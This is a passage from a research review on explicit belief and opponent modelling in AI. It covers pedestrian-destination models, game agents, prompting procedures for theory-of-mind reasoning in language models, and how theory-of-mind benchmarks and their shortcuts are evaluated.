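The model with labels but no bottleneck is the same as the full model except that it predicts the destination directly from the embeddings. Its accuracy differed from that of the model without labels by between −1.3 and +2.2 percentage points. Adding the bottleneck raised accuracy by a further 4.8 to 9.2 points, with the largest gains on new people. On these figures, most of the improvement came from the module.

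However, in a second comparison, the same researchers trained each model five times instead of three, and the model without a bottleneck was more accurate, at 25.3% against 19.6%. When they made false beliefs more common, the two models were almost level, at 30.2% and 30.5%. Doering and colleagues therefore claim only that the model with a bottleneck stays competitive while providing beliefs and desires that a user can edit, not that it predicts better.

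The belief estimates contribute little to any accuracy the bottleneck adds. A version without them came within one percentage point of the full model's accuracy, while a version without desire estimates did much worse. Pedestrians wrongly believed that up to five of the 24 places were closed, so their preferences predicted their destinations far better than their beliefs did.

The belief estimates were also poor. About 76% were right, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time. A fairer measure is the F1 score for places believed closed, which is high only if the model finds most of these places and raises few false alarms. On the test trips it was 0.39. It rose to 0.52 when the simulator made false beliefs more common, and Doering and colleagues infer that the score was low largely because false beliefs were rare. But F1 tends to rise anyway as places believed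 closed become more common. Labelling every place "closed" would have scored about 0.24 in the first setting and 0.46 in the second, so the model's lead over this rule shrank from about 0.15 to 0.06.

The full model was also tested on two new patterns of belief. One combines five closures that had all occurred separately in training, and the other includes two places that no training pattern had closed. On these patterns, the model's accuracy fell by about two points for the same people and rose by about two for new people. Because its predictions depend so little on its belief estimates, this stability is weak evidence that the estimates generalise.

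### Setting an open location to closed

Doering and colleagues tested the effect of editing beliefs halfway through trips to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places. They set the belief about the true destination to "closed" and the beliefs about the other three places for the same activity to "open", and changed nothing else.

The predicted probability of the original destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for the same people and 2.4 points for new people. The three alternatives together gained about 0.6 points. These effects are in the right direction but very small. The probability of the original destination should have dropped to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed. When the researchers averaged each pedestrian's results before the statistical test, the drop was clearly significant only for new people.

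Editing desires worked much better. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who preferred a different activity raised the predicted probability of that activity by roughly 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the replacement was constructed.

They also tested whether the edited model could predict where a pedestrian with the edited belief would go, by having the simulator choose a new destination for that pedestrian. The model's first choice matched the simulator's in only 6% to 9% of cases. In the setting with few false beliefs, closing the original destination did not even lower the average probability the model gave it on this wider set of trips. The system therefore has an explicit belief model but has learned to give it very little weight.

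### Explicit and implicit opponent models in games

Doering and colleagues' model only observes, but an agent in a game also has to act. Such an agent may be able to respond well to an opponent without describing that opponent correctly. Researchers call this problem opponent modelling and have long disagreed about whether the model should be explicit. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods that predict other agents' actions, goals and beliefs under widely differing assumptions.

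He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016) argued for implicit models in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward from each available action, and added a second network that encoded the opponent's past behaviour. They trained both networks only to estimate rewards. In one version, the agent joined the opponent's encoding to its description of the game. In another, called a mixture of experts, the encoding determined how much weight to give each of several reward estimates. Both versions beat an ordinary DQN in a simple football game and in quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players must decide when to buzz in.

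He and colleagues then added explicit labels by training the opponent network to also predict the opponent's next action or type. In quiz bowl, action labels raised the simpler version's average reward from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the mixture of experts' from 1.29 to 1.00. In football, they changed the average reward by only about 0.01 either way. He and colleagues concluded that explicit modelling brings limited improvement. But their agent did not use the predicted labels to choose its actions; the labels only helped shape the network's encoding of the opponent. Like Doering and colleagues' model without a bottleneck, the experiment tests the value of labels, not of a separate module.

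They did think explicit models were better suited to games with hidden information, where it is clear what the agent needs to predict. In bridge, for example, each player needs to know what cards their partner holds. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) built agents with a belief module that estimates the partner's hidden information and a policy module that uses this estimate to choose an action. An agent also earns a reward when its action improves its partner's beliefs. If a bid raises the probability that the partner assigns to the agent's true hand from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the extra reward is proportional to ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. These agents played almost optimally in a small card game and also learned to bid in bridge without opponents. Tian and colleagues left open how well they would cooperate with partners who reason differently.

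### Does an explicit model restrict generalisation?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, argue that an explicit opponent model "may restrict the generalizability of the methods". For their own agent, they had a reinforcement learning algorithm practise against many different opponents in small card games, then trained a transformer to reproduce the whole course of that learning. The transformer adapts to a new opponent using the record of earlier rounds against that opponent, without changing its parameters. Within a limited number of rounds, it earned more against unfamiliar opponents than either a standard learning algorithm or an equilibrium strategy, which plays safe and does not exploit mistakes.

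This shows that an implicit model can generalise to new opponents. None of the compared methods had an explicit opponent model, so the comparison does not test whether explicit models generalise less well. That claim appears in an appendix without an experiment to support it. The appendix also suggests that adding an explicit model could make the agent easier to understand.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, describing explicit models as more adaptive in theory, though hard to learn. It objects that agents with implicit models lack an explicit mechanism for adapting to new opponents during play. Li and colleagues' agent weakens this objection because it adapts using the record of play.

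*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid, where fog hides everything more than a few squares away. A separate module uses observations of the opponent to estimate, for every square, the probability that the opponent is heading there. The agent's main network, again a DQN, receives this map as an extra input. The module models goals rather than beliefs, but it is explicit in the same sense, because a researcher can read or erase the map. The labels are created after a game by treating the place where the opponent next found food as the goal it was pursuing.

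Petran and Edelkamp trained the agent against one kind of food-seeking opponent and tested it against two others. One also looked for food but chose its targets differently. The other, a tracker, could see through the fog and tried to deny the agent the food nearest to it. The table shows how many more pieces of food per game the agent collected than a DQN without the module, on a map with seven pieces, and what happened when the researchers erased the map during the test.

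| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, map erased | Thin fog | Thin fog, map erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker from training | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New food-seeker | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The advantage carried over to the new food-seeker, so the benefit of an explicit model was not limited to the opponent the agent had trained against. Erasing the map removed the advantage in most cases, which suggests that the agent was using the predictions. There was almost no advantage against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the agent has to find out a food-seeker's goal, whereas the tracker's goal is the agent itself, and the agent already knows its own position.

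These figures come from settings in which the ordinary DQN also learned to play properly. In other settings, the DQN often failed to learn, while the agent with the module never failed. Much of the module's advantage in those settings remained when the researchers erased the map, so the module also seems to help by making training more stable.

The experiment has several limitations. Each result rests on three training runs, and for the new food-seeker in thick fog, the variation between runs was as large as the average gain. The goal module had already seen that opponent's style of play in preliminary training, so the opponent was new only to the rest of the agent. An erased map is also an unfamiliar input, which could itself hurt performance. The ordinary DQN had no record of past observations and no opponent model, so the comparison cannot show whether an implicit model with the same information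 would have done as well.

An explicit model that predicts the wrong thing can still restrict an agent. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises methods that learn to predict an opponent's next action, because they assume that actions reveal intentions equally well in every environment. It proposes predicting the agent's own future rewards instead, as a measure of how the opponent affects the agent. Predictions can also be inaccurate. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that in some small games with hidden information, existing methods fail to model even opponents who never change their strategy. Results with language models are also mixed. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a response format that included an estimate of the opponent's strategy helped GPT-5.4 in one role and hurt Qwen2.5 against one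 type of opponent.

Doering and colleagues' system has a more basic restriction, because it has one belief variable for each of the 24 places and cannot represent a belief about any other place. They suggest replacing the fixed list with a component that can score any place it is given. Belief labels would still be hard to get outside the simulator, where nobody can look up what a pedestrian believes. As one substitute, they propose using announced disruptions, such as a station closure. If people change their routes only after the announcement, their choices offer some evidence of what they believed before and after it.

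## Adding belief tracking to a language model without retraining it

A language model can track beliefs without the labelled training data that a belief module needs, if a separate program guides it while it answers. The program controls which prompts the model receives and in what order, and it stores the intermediate results as text or data that a person can read and edit. The model's parameters do not change, and the explicit belief model sits outside the neural network.

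### A graph of who believes what

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, built SymbolicToM, which keeps a separate graph for each point of view in a story. The nodes are characters, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "the marble is in the basket". One graph holds the true state of the world, another holds what Sally believes, another holds what Anne thinks Sally believes, and so on up to an order the user chooses. The number of belief graphs grows quickly, from four for two characters at the second order to 625 for five characters at the fourth.

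The system reads the story one sentence at a time. After Sally has left, it reads "Anne moves the marble to the box".

1. A model trained to detect contradictions finds the edges that the sentence makes false, here "the marble is in the basket".
2. A language model states the result of the action, "The marble is in the box", and another program turns this into a new edge.
3. The system looks for witnesses, meaning all characters connected to the new edge in the graph of the true state. In practice, these are the people in the room.
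4. It updates every graph that involves only witnesses and leaves the rest alone.

Anne is the only witness, so her own graph now has the marble in the box. Sally's graph doesn't change, and neither does the graph of what Anne thinks Sally believes. To answer "Where does Anne think Sally will look for the marble?", the system picks that last graph, collects the story sentences behind its edges, and gives them to the language model with the simpler question "Where is the marble?", which doesn't require the model to reason about beliefs.

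In 2023, SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's score on ToMi by 38 percentage points, to 92%. Sclar and colleagues also changed the structure of the stories, and models they had trained on ToMi did badly on the altered stories. On stories that joined two false-belief episodes, SymbolicToM raised GPT-4 from 58% to 100% and LLaMA-7B from 17% to 99%. GPT-3.5 went from 1% to 100%, but mainly because, unaided, it had responded that the story did not contain the information instead of answering. All these models are long out of date, so their unaided scores are little guide to how current models perform.

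The method's assumptions matter more today. SymbolicToM relies on events being in chronological order and questions having a fixed form, so that simple code can extract the names. Rewording the stories made the contradiction detector and the edge extraction less reliable, though large gains remained. The rule for deciding who witnesses an event is also crude because, as Sclar and colleagues point out, someone "in the USA" does not see everything that happens there.

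In the version of the story where Sally secretly watches through the window, the system would wrongly predict that she will look in the basket, because the rule does not count someone outside the room as a witness. A better witness detector would correct that prediction, but the system would then wrongly record that Anne thinks Sally knows about the box, because it treats any two witnesses as aware of each other.

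### Filtering the story to what a character saw

SimToM, which Wilf and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the graphs with two prompts. Consider this story:

1. Sally and Anne are in the playroom.
2. Sally puts the marble in the basket.
3. Sally goes out to the garden.
4. Anne moves the marble to the box.
5. Sally waters the roses.

The first prompt contains the whole story and an instruction to repeat only the events Sally knows about. A correct response keeps sentences 1, 2, 3 and 5. The second prompt contains this shorter story and the question "Where will Sally look for the marble?" The box is no longer in the story, so "basket" is the obvious answer. If the model wrongly keeps sentence 4 in its first response, the second question is about as hard as the original one, and if it drops sentence 2, the shorter story no longer contains the answer.

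Decompose-ToM, which Sarangi and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends the same idea to nested beliefs. It identifies the outermost character in the question, reduces the story to what that character knew, removes one level of nesting from the question, and repeats. "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" becomes "Where will Sally look?", asked about Anne's version of events. The method handles the window story correctly if each filtering step is right. Anne never noticed Sally watching, so Anne's version omits it, and the second round of filtering removes the move to the box.

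Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, compared prompts of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, using four test sets. They reimplemented SymbolicToM as a two-stage prompt, without the original's specialised components. For Llama, it was the best prompt on Hi-ToM, where accuracy rose from 41.4% to 47.5%, and on OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters. SimToM was best in only one of the twelve combinations of model and test set, raising Qwen's OpenToM score from 40.5% to 45.6%. In the other nine, the best prompt was a plain instruction to write down beliefs, general step-by-step reasoning, or a reminder of the character's mental state.

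Even the best prompt added between 0.2 and 14 points, and these gains are somewhat overstated because each winner was picked after the results were in. Showing the model a few answered questions about the same story often worked better. On OpenToM, this raised Llama to 56.4% and Qwen to 60.4%, though the answers can reveal facts that help with the test question. However, it lowered GPT-oss from 35.6% to 28.9%.

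### Tracing thoughts from actions

Graphs and filters use what a character saw but ignore what the character then did, which is the main evidence in inverse planning. Thought-tracing, described in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), uses both. It adapts sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that tracks a changing hidden state with a small set of weighted guesses. In thought-tracing, the guesses are sentences about somebody's thoughts. Unlike AutoToM, it has no fixed list of mental variables, and it runs without access to the question.

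1. The language model separates the chosen character's actions from the rest of the text and notes what the character perceived at each point.
2. It writes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts, which start with equal weights.
3. At each later step, it extends every hypothesis to take in the new events.
4. When the character acts, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, choosing from six options between "very likely (around 90%)" and "very unlikely (below 10%)". Code turns the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
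5. If too few hypotheses carry most of the weight, the system resamples. It draws four hypotheses from the current set in proportion to their weights, so good ones are copied and bad ones tend to disappear. If the survivors are too alike, the model paraphrases them.
6. Finally, the model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step and inserts the summaries into the story. A model then answers questions about this annotated text.

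Suppose the first of four hypotheses is rated 0.9 and the other three 0.1 each. Dividing by the total of 1.2 gives a weight of 0.75 for the first and about 0.08 for each of the others. The effective number of hypotheses is usually measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1.7 here. If this number is below the threshold, the system resamples, and on average three of the four new hypotheses will be copies of the first.

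Kim and colleagues tested four models. ParaphrasedToMi is Sclar and colleagues' reworded version of ToMi. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and a model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Model | Alone | Step-by-step reasoning | Thought-tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
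| | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.3 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| FANToM | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
| MMToM-QA | GPT-4o | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
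| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.5 | 41.5 | 46.0 | 53.0 |

Tracing improved every model on every benchmark except Llama on MMToM-QA, although Kim and colleagues write that there were no exceptions. On MMToM-QA, with tracing alone, all four models improved on questions about beliefs and got worse on questions about goals. Kim and colleagues read through the errors and found a likely reason. When somebody searching an apartment keeps coming across the same object, the models tend to assume the person wants it, whereas people conclude the opposite because the person keeps walking past it.

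Without the notes on what the character perceived, GPT-4o lost 16.2 points on ParaphrasedToMi, almost exactly what tracing had added, and Llama and Gemini also lost nearly all of their gains. Giving every hypothesis equal weight lowered the three models' scores by only 2 to 4 points. These ablations suggest that on stories about moved objects, thought-tracing works mostly for the same reason as SimToM, and the weighting adds little. On MMToM-QA, where a person's actions provide more of the evidence, the weighting mattered more for Llama and Gemini.

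### Revising hypotheses about other players

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to an agent that has to act. The paper tests a GPT-4-based agent in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated multi-agent environments. The agent forms hypotheses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", not about where that player thinks an object is.

After an encounter, the language model proposes a strategy that would explain what the other player has done so far, and it sees its best earlier hypotheses so that it can refine them. Each hypothesis then has to predict the other player's next move. A correct prediction earns a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one −1, and the system updates the hypothesis's value *V* by

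V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Once the value reaches 0.7, the agent plans with that hypothesis and stops generating new ones. If a hypothesis starts at 0, successive correct predictions raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so it needs four in a row to pass 0.7. One mistake then drops it to 0.23 and the agent considers alternatives again, which lets it detect a change in an opponent's strategy fairly quickly.

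The table shows average rewards against some of the 30 sets of opponents or partners. In the first game, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors and then challenge each other. In the second, two cooks on opposite sides of a kitchen make soup. The other language-model agents used the same prompts and low-level controls but lacked the hypotheses.

| Game and other player | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | Best reinforcement-learning agent |
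|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, always rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, counters the agent's last choice | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 |
| Cooking, skilled partner | 628 | 403 | 244 |
| Cooking, unhelpful partner | 427 | 398 | 62 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 34.5 |

The agent's advantage in the kitchen was much larger when adapting to its partner was useful. In an eight-player version of rock-paper-scissors, where the agent keeps separate hypotheses about each opponent, it did best in six of eight scenarios. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a reinforcement-learning agent called OPRE earned more in eight of ten scenarios. Cross and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed policy can do well in that game without identifying the opponent, and because GPT-4 wasted time crossing the map for resources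 when closer ones were available.

Scoring the hypotheses was important. GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right strategy by reasoning alone, but not consistently, and keeping even a few old hypotheses under consideration improved results considerably. Each language-model agent played only five episodes per scenario, so small differences in results mean little. Hypothetical Minds was the most expensive of these agents, at about $10 per episode, while the others cost $4 to $8.

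### Simulating physical and mental consequences

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) uses MENTIS, the most elaborate of these procedures, to predict what somebody will do next. A world model is a system that predicts how a situation will develop. Fei and Zhao argue that most world models track only the physical scene, and that a useful one must also track what the people in it believe, want, feel and consider acceptable.

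Suppose Alice has hidden Bob's present in the closet and Bob is searching the living room. MENTIS first has the language model write out the physical and mental state of the scene in a structured form. It then derives what Alice can see and infer, which may be incomplete or wrong. Each candidate action has a physical part, such as pointing towards the kitchen, and a mental part, such as the aim of sending Bob the wrong way. Next, the model predicts the physical result (the present stays in the closet) and the mental one (Bob thinks it may be in the kitchen). The model rates each predicted outcome for physical plausibility, consistency with Alice's mind and social appropriateness, and ordinary code picks the action with the best combined score.

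Fei and Zhao tested eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 448 scenes with six possible actions each. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy. People scored 98.5.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Options only, no story | 31.3 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six such attempts | 77.9 |
| Free notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
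| Structured physical and mental state first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental state | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical state | 71.4 |

The full procedure was best for every model, so explicit structure still helped some of the strongest models available in mid-2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat a direct answer by 26.4 points on scenes about relations between people and by 14.0 on scenes about objects. Fei and Zhao overstate their results when they conclude that explicit mental modelling is "necessary for predicting human decisions", because plain reasoning with a majority vote scored 77.9 without it, higher than MENTIS with the mental part removed. The 12-point drop from removing that part doesn't measure the value of tracking beliefs alone, because the part also included emotions, intentions and social norms.

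They also replaced steps one at a time with correct answers written by people, to find which step caused the most errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, correct predictions of each action's effects added 3.5 points, a correct initial state added 2.8, and a correct account of what the person observed added 1.7. Predicting how the situation would change was the hardest step, and SymbolicToM and SimToM barely attempt it.

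### How general the procedures are

Negative transfer comes from training, so these methods can't cause it. Switching the procedure off leaves the original model, with its arithmetic ability intact. But answers can get worse while the procedure is on. With thought-tracing, GPT-4o's accuracy on ParaphrasedToMi fell from 80.5% to 67.5% on true-belief questions, though it rose from 38.5% to 84.5% on false-belief questions. SymbolicToM made the Flan-T5 models worse at saying where an object really was. For the larger model, this was partly because the shortened stories often mentioned only one container, and the model then tended to name the room.

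Each procedure also makes assumptions about the task. SymbolicToM is designed for objects and places, Hypothetical Minds needs a person to write the rules of each game into its prompts, and the tests of MENTIS supplied a list of possible actions. A result from Saxena and colleagues suggests that belief tracking can be useful for only a narrow range of questions. They used DynToM, which asks how people's mental states relate to each other and change from scene to scene. When the prompt included correct tables of those states, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.2%, Llama-3.1-8B 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%, only 1.5 to 6.5 points more than without help. Even a perfect belief tracker would have left most of these models' errors uncorrected.

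It is less clear how strong the underlying model has to be. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B inside Hypothetical Minds. But MENTIS improved on direct answers by 28.0 points with GPT-4.1 and by only 21.1 with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can hold if a model must be good enough to carry out each step, and weaker models that meet this requirement have more to gain. GPT-4.1 is weak only compared with the other models in the MENTIS test. SymbolicToM could help a model as small as LLaMA-7B because other programs found the contradictions and worked out who had seen what.

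### Deciding when to track beliefs

None of these systems solves the problem Wagner and colleagues raised about written tests, which is how an agent decides whether someone's beliefs matter and how deeply to nest them. SymbolicToM takes the characters and the order of belief from the wording of the question. SimToM has to be given the character whose view it filters for, and in thought-tracing the user names the character to follow. Hypothetical Minds models the other players because its designers built it for games in which those players' strategies matter.

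Fei and Zhao say the effort is worthwhile when three conditions hold: the person sees the situation differently from how it is, mental states affect which action is sensible or acceptable, and actions carry a social meaning. A robot hand closing around a cup meets none of these conditions, but a household robot deciding whether to hand somebody the cup may meet all three. MENTIS does not check the conditions and runs every stage on every scene.

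Letting a model decide when to consider mental states is risky, at least with small models. SimpleToM is a set of two-sentence stories that avoid words like "thinks" and "sees". When Saxena and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on it, the model answered 99.4% of direct questions about a character's mental state correctly. It correctly predicted what the character would do next only 28.9% of the time, which rose to 63.2% when it was reminded of the mental state. The model could identify the relevant belief but often failed to use it without a reminder.

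## What theory-of-mind benchmarks measure

Claims about how well language models identify beliefs rest mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Nearly all of them derive from the Sally-Anne task. They differ in where the stories come from, what the questions are about and how a model has to answer, so high scores on two benchmarks can mean quite different things. The table shows the kind of question each benchmark contains.

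| Test set | Material | Kind of question | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Short templated stories | Where will Sally look for the marble? | Open |
| Hi-ToM | Longer templated stories | Where does Emma think Aiden thinks the pear is? | 15 options |
| FANToM | Conversations people join and leave | Who knows the breed of Linda's dog? | Options, lists, free text |
| OpenToM | Longer narratives | How does Matthew feel about the bananas being moved? | 2 or 3 options |
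| ExploreToM | Stories found by adversarial search | In which room will she look for the banana? | Open, yes/no |
| ToMATO | Role-played dialogue | What does the speaker want from this conversation? | Options |
| ToMBench | Battery of eight kinds of task | Did anyone say something tactless? | 4 options |
| MMToM-QA | Video and text, one person | What is Karen looking for? | Options |
| MuMA-ToM | Video and text, people interacting | Is he trying to help her? | Options |

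### From templates to video

A program generates ToMi's stories by filling a template with names, rooms and containers. It has the characters enter, leave and move an object, then works out the answers from a record of who was present. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to fourth-order questions. Its stories average 26 lines, compared with nine in ToMi, and always have five characters.

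1. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves.
2. Charlotte leaves.
3. Benjamin leaves.
4. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves.
5. Isabella moves the pear back to the red chest and leaves.

The program also inserts irrelevant lines, such as one about Benjamin losing his watch. In many stories, a character later makes a false claim about where the object is; in this one, Aiden publicly claims that the pear is in a blue drawer. The prompt includes a rule that a character tends to trust a speaker who left the room later than they did, so Emma would believe Aiden. Questions about these claims therefore partly test whether a model can apply an unusual rule.

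*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses small talk instead of stories. It contains 256 conversations, written by a language model, in which people come and go. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. The model being tested reads the whole conversation, then says in free text what breed Kailey would think the dog is, chooses between two descriptions of Kailey's belief, lists everyone who knows the breed, and answers yes or no for each person. The correct answers all depend on who heard Linda. A strict score called "All" gives credit only if every answer about the dog's breed, except the free-text one, is right.

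ExploreToM goes back to computed answers, but it chooses its stories by having a program search possible sequences of actions for ones that a language model gets wrong. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 13,309 questions in the released sample, more than two-thirds of them about second-order beliefs.

In OpenToM's narratives, characters have preferences as well as locations. For example, Matthew loves bananas and wants them within easy reach, but they end up farther away. The model has to say whether his attitude is positive, neutral or negative. It also has to answer questions about where things are in this kind of story.

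The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ToMATO, a benchmark in which two language models hold a conversation, each with information the other lacks. The models play characters and put their characters' thoughts into words, which provide the answers to questions about beliefs, knowledge, desires, intentions and emotions. These answers are harder to check than a record of who was in a room.

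ToMBench is a broad battery of 2,860 questions in English and Chinese. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists faux pas stories among ToMBench's eight kinds of task. In a typical faux pas story, a guest mocks the curtains without knowing that the host has just made them. *CogToM*, by Tong, Yue and colleagues, describes a newer battery with more than 8,000 questions from 46 experimental designs. Breadth makes it less likely that one trick explains the whole score, but it makes the average harder to interpret.

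Benchmarks that include video are closest to inverse planning. In a household scene, for example, Karen opens the fridge and then the microwave, which contains a bag of chips, but she doesn't take the chips. The model has to infer that she is probably looking for something else.

### Altered false-belief tasks

The first dispute about language models was over much simpler tasks. In one of Michal Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

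In 2023, Tomer Ullman made small changes to items like this one, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn and had no reason to believe the label. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 often passed the original item but failed the altered one, still predicting that Sam would expect chocolate. The model seemed to have learned what usually happens in stories about mislabelled bags.

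In a later reply to this argument, Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, point out that the transparent bag adds a demand that has little to do with theory of mind. The reader must know what transparency implies and connect it to what Sam can see. A model that fails may lack that physical knowledge or fail to apply it. People also do worse on the altered items, though not as badly as the models.

The wording of a story can also mislead. If the story adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents of the bag, it may suggest that the label is Sam's best evidence, although in a real room this fact would be too obvious to notice. Hu and colleagues recommend using control questions to test the extra demands separately, and measuring how well people do instead of assuming they will be perfect.

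Success on a theory-of-mind item may not reflect theory of mind. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. A developer may also train a model on published failures, in which case its success on those items is little evidence of how it will do on new ones. GPT-3.5's failures are now out of date, but it is still hard to separate theory of mind from everything else an item requires.

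### State tracking and mental-state inference

A system can answer the standard Sally-Anne question by recording where the marble was when Sally left. This is state tracking, which means following where objects and people are through a story. To understand Karen's search, an observer also has to infer her goal from what she saw and how she responded, because a list of locations doesn't include what she wants.

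In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the benchmarks' difficulty comes from tracking the state of the story. In their system, a language model translates the story into a formal planning language, which specifies what must be true before each action and what changes after it. Ordinary code then carries out the valid actions and records each resulting state, and the language model answers the question from this record.

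With step-by-step reasoning alone, GPT-4o scored 61.4% on MMToM-QA and 41.8% on MuMA-ToM. Translating the story without computing the states raised its scores to 77.4% and 79.6%. With the computed states, it scored 88.3% and 88.8%. People scored 82.5% and 93.5%. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on these benchmarks mainly because they parse stories and track states unreliably, not because they reason poorly about beliefs.

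The experiment supports this only if "state" is defined broadly, because the record includes both where things are and which person has seen each object and heard each remark. Working out that Kailey did not hear about the dog is most of what a FANToM question requires, so the code also did part of the perspective-taking.

On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions, but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. This is also surprising, because goal questions are supposed to need more than tracking. Perhaps the model could make the inference once it had a clean list of what the person had seen and passed over. Yi and colleagues read 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 13 to a wrong or incomplete record and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct one. In one of the reasoning errors, the model decided that Karen must be looking for chips because she had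 seen them.

The distinction helps describe a question, but a benchmark's name or average score does not show which skill limited a model. For example, OpenToM includes both kinds of question, and even a goal question can be hard mainly because the story is long.

*OmniToM* (2026) makes a model write out every character's beliefs before labelling them. Nine models had trouble finding the beliefs in the story, but labelling went better. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored between 73 and 93 across seven kinds of story when labelling what kind of content a belief had and where it came from.

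### The shortcut audit

A model may need neither skill if some feature of the dataset reveals the answers. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight datasets for such shortcuts. They first gave a language model a small sample of questions with answers, balanced across question types, and had it propose rules that might predict the answers. The rules included "choose the last container mentioned" and "choose the longest option".

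Zhong and colleagues turned each rule into a few lines of code and scored it on different questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points above a baseline and the difference was statistically significant. The baseline was the better of random guessing and always giving the most common answer. A rule therefore needed at least 70% accuracy when there were two equally common options, but only about 27% when there were 15.

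A separate check looked for word-level cues, such as the length of an option or how many words it shares with the story. For a cue Z and a label Y that says whether an option is correct, the mutual information is

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of cue and label. It is zero if the cue gives no information about which option is right. Dividing by the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the cue, gives a score from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues averaged the scores for all cues and flagged a dataset if the average was 0.15 or more.

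Suppose every question has two options. If the longer one is correct 80% of the time, length scores 0.28, and if it is correct 70% of the time, length scores 0.12. Averaging the scores for different cues can hide a strong one. If length scores 0.28 and word overlap scores 0, the average is 0.14 and the dataset passes.

ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM failed the audit, while OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM passed. In ExploreToM, 58% of the questions are about rooms, and naming the only or most prominent room answers 98% of them correctly. Naming the last container mentioned answers 72% of the remaining questions correctly. A model that followed these two rules would therefore get 87% of all the questions right without considering anyone's beliefs.

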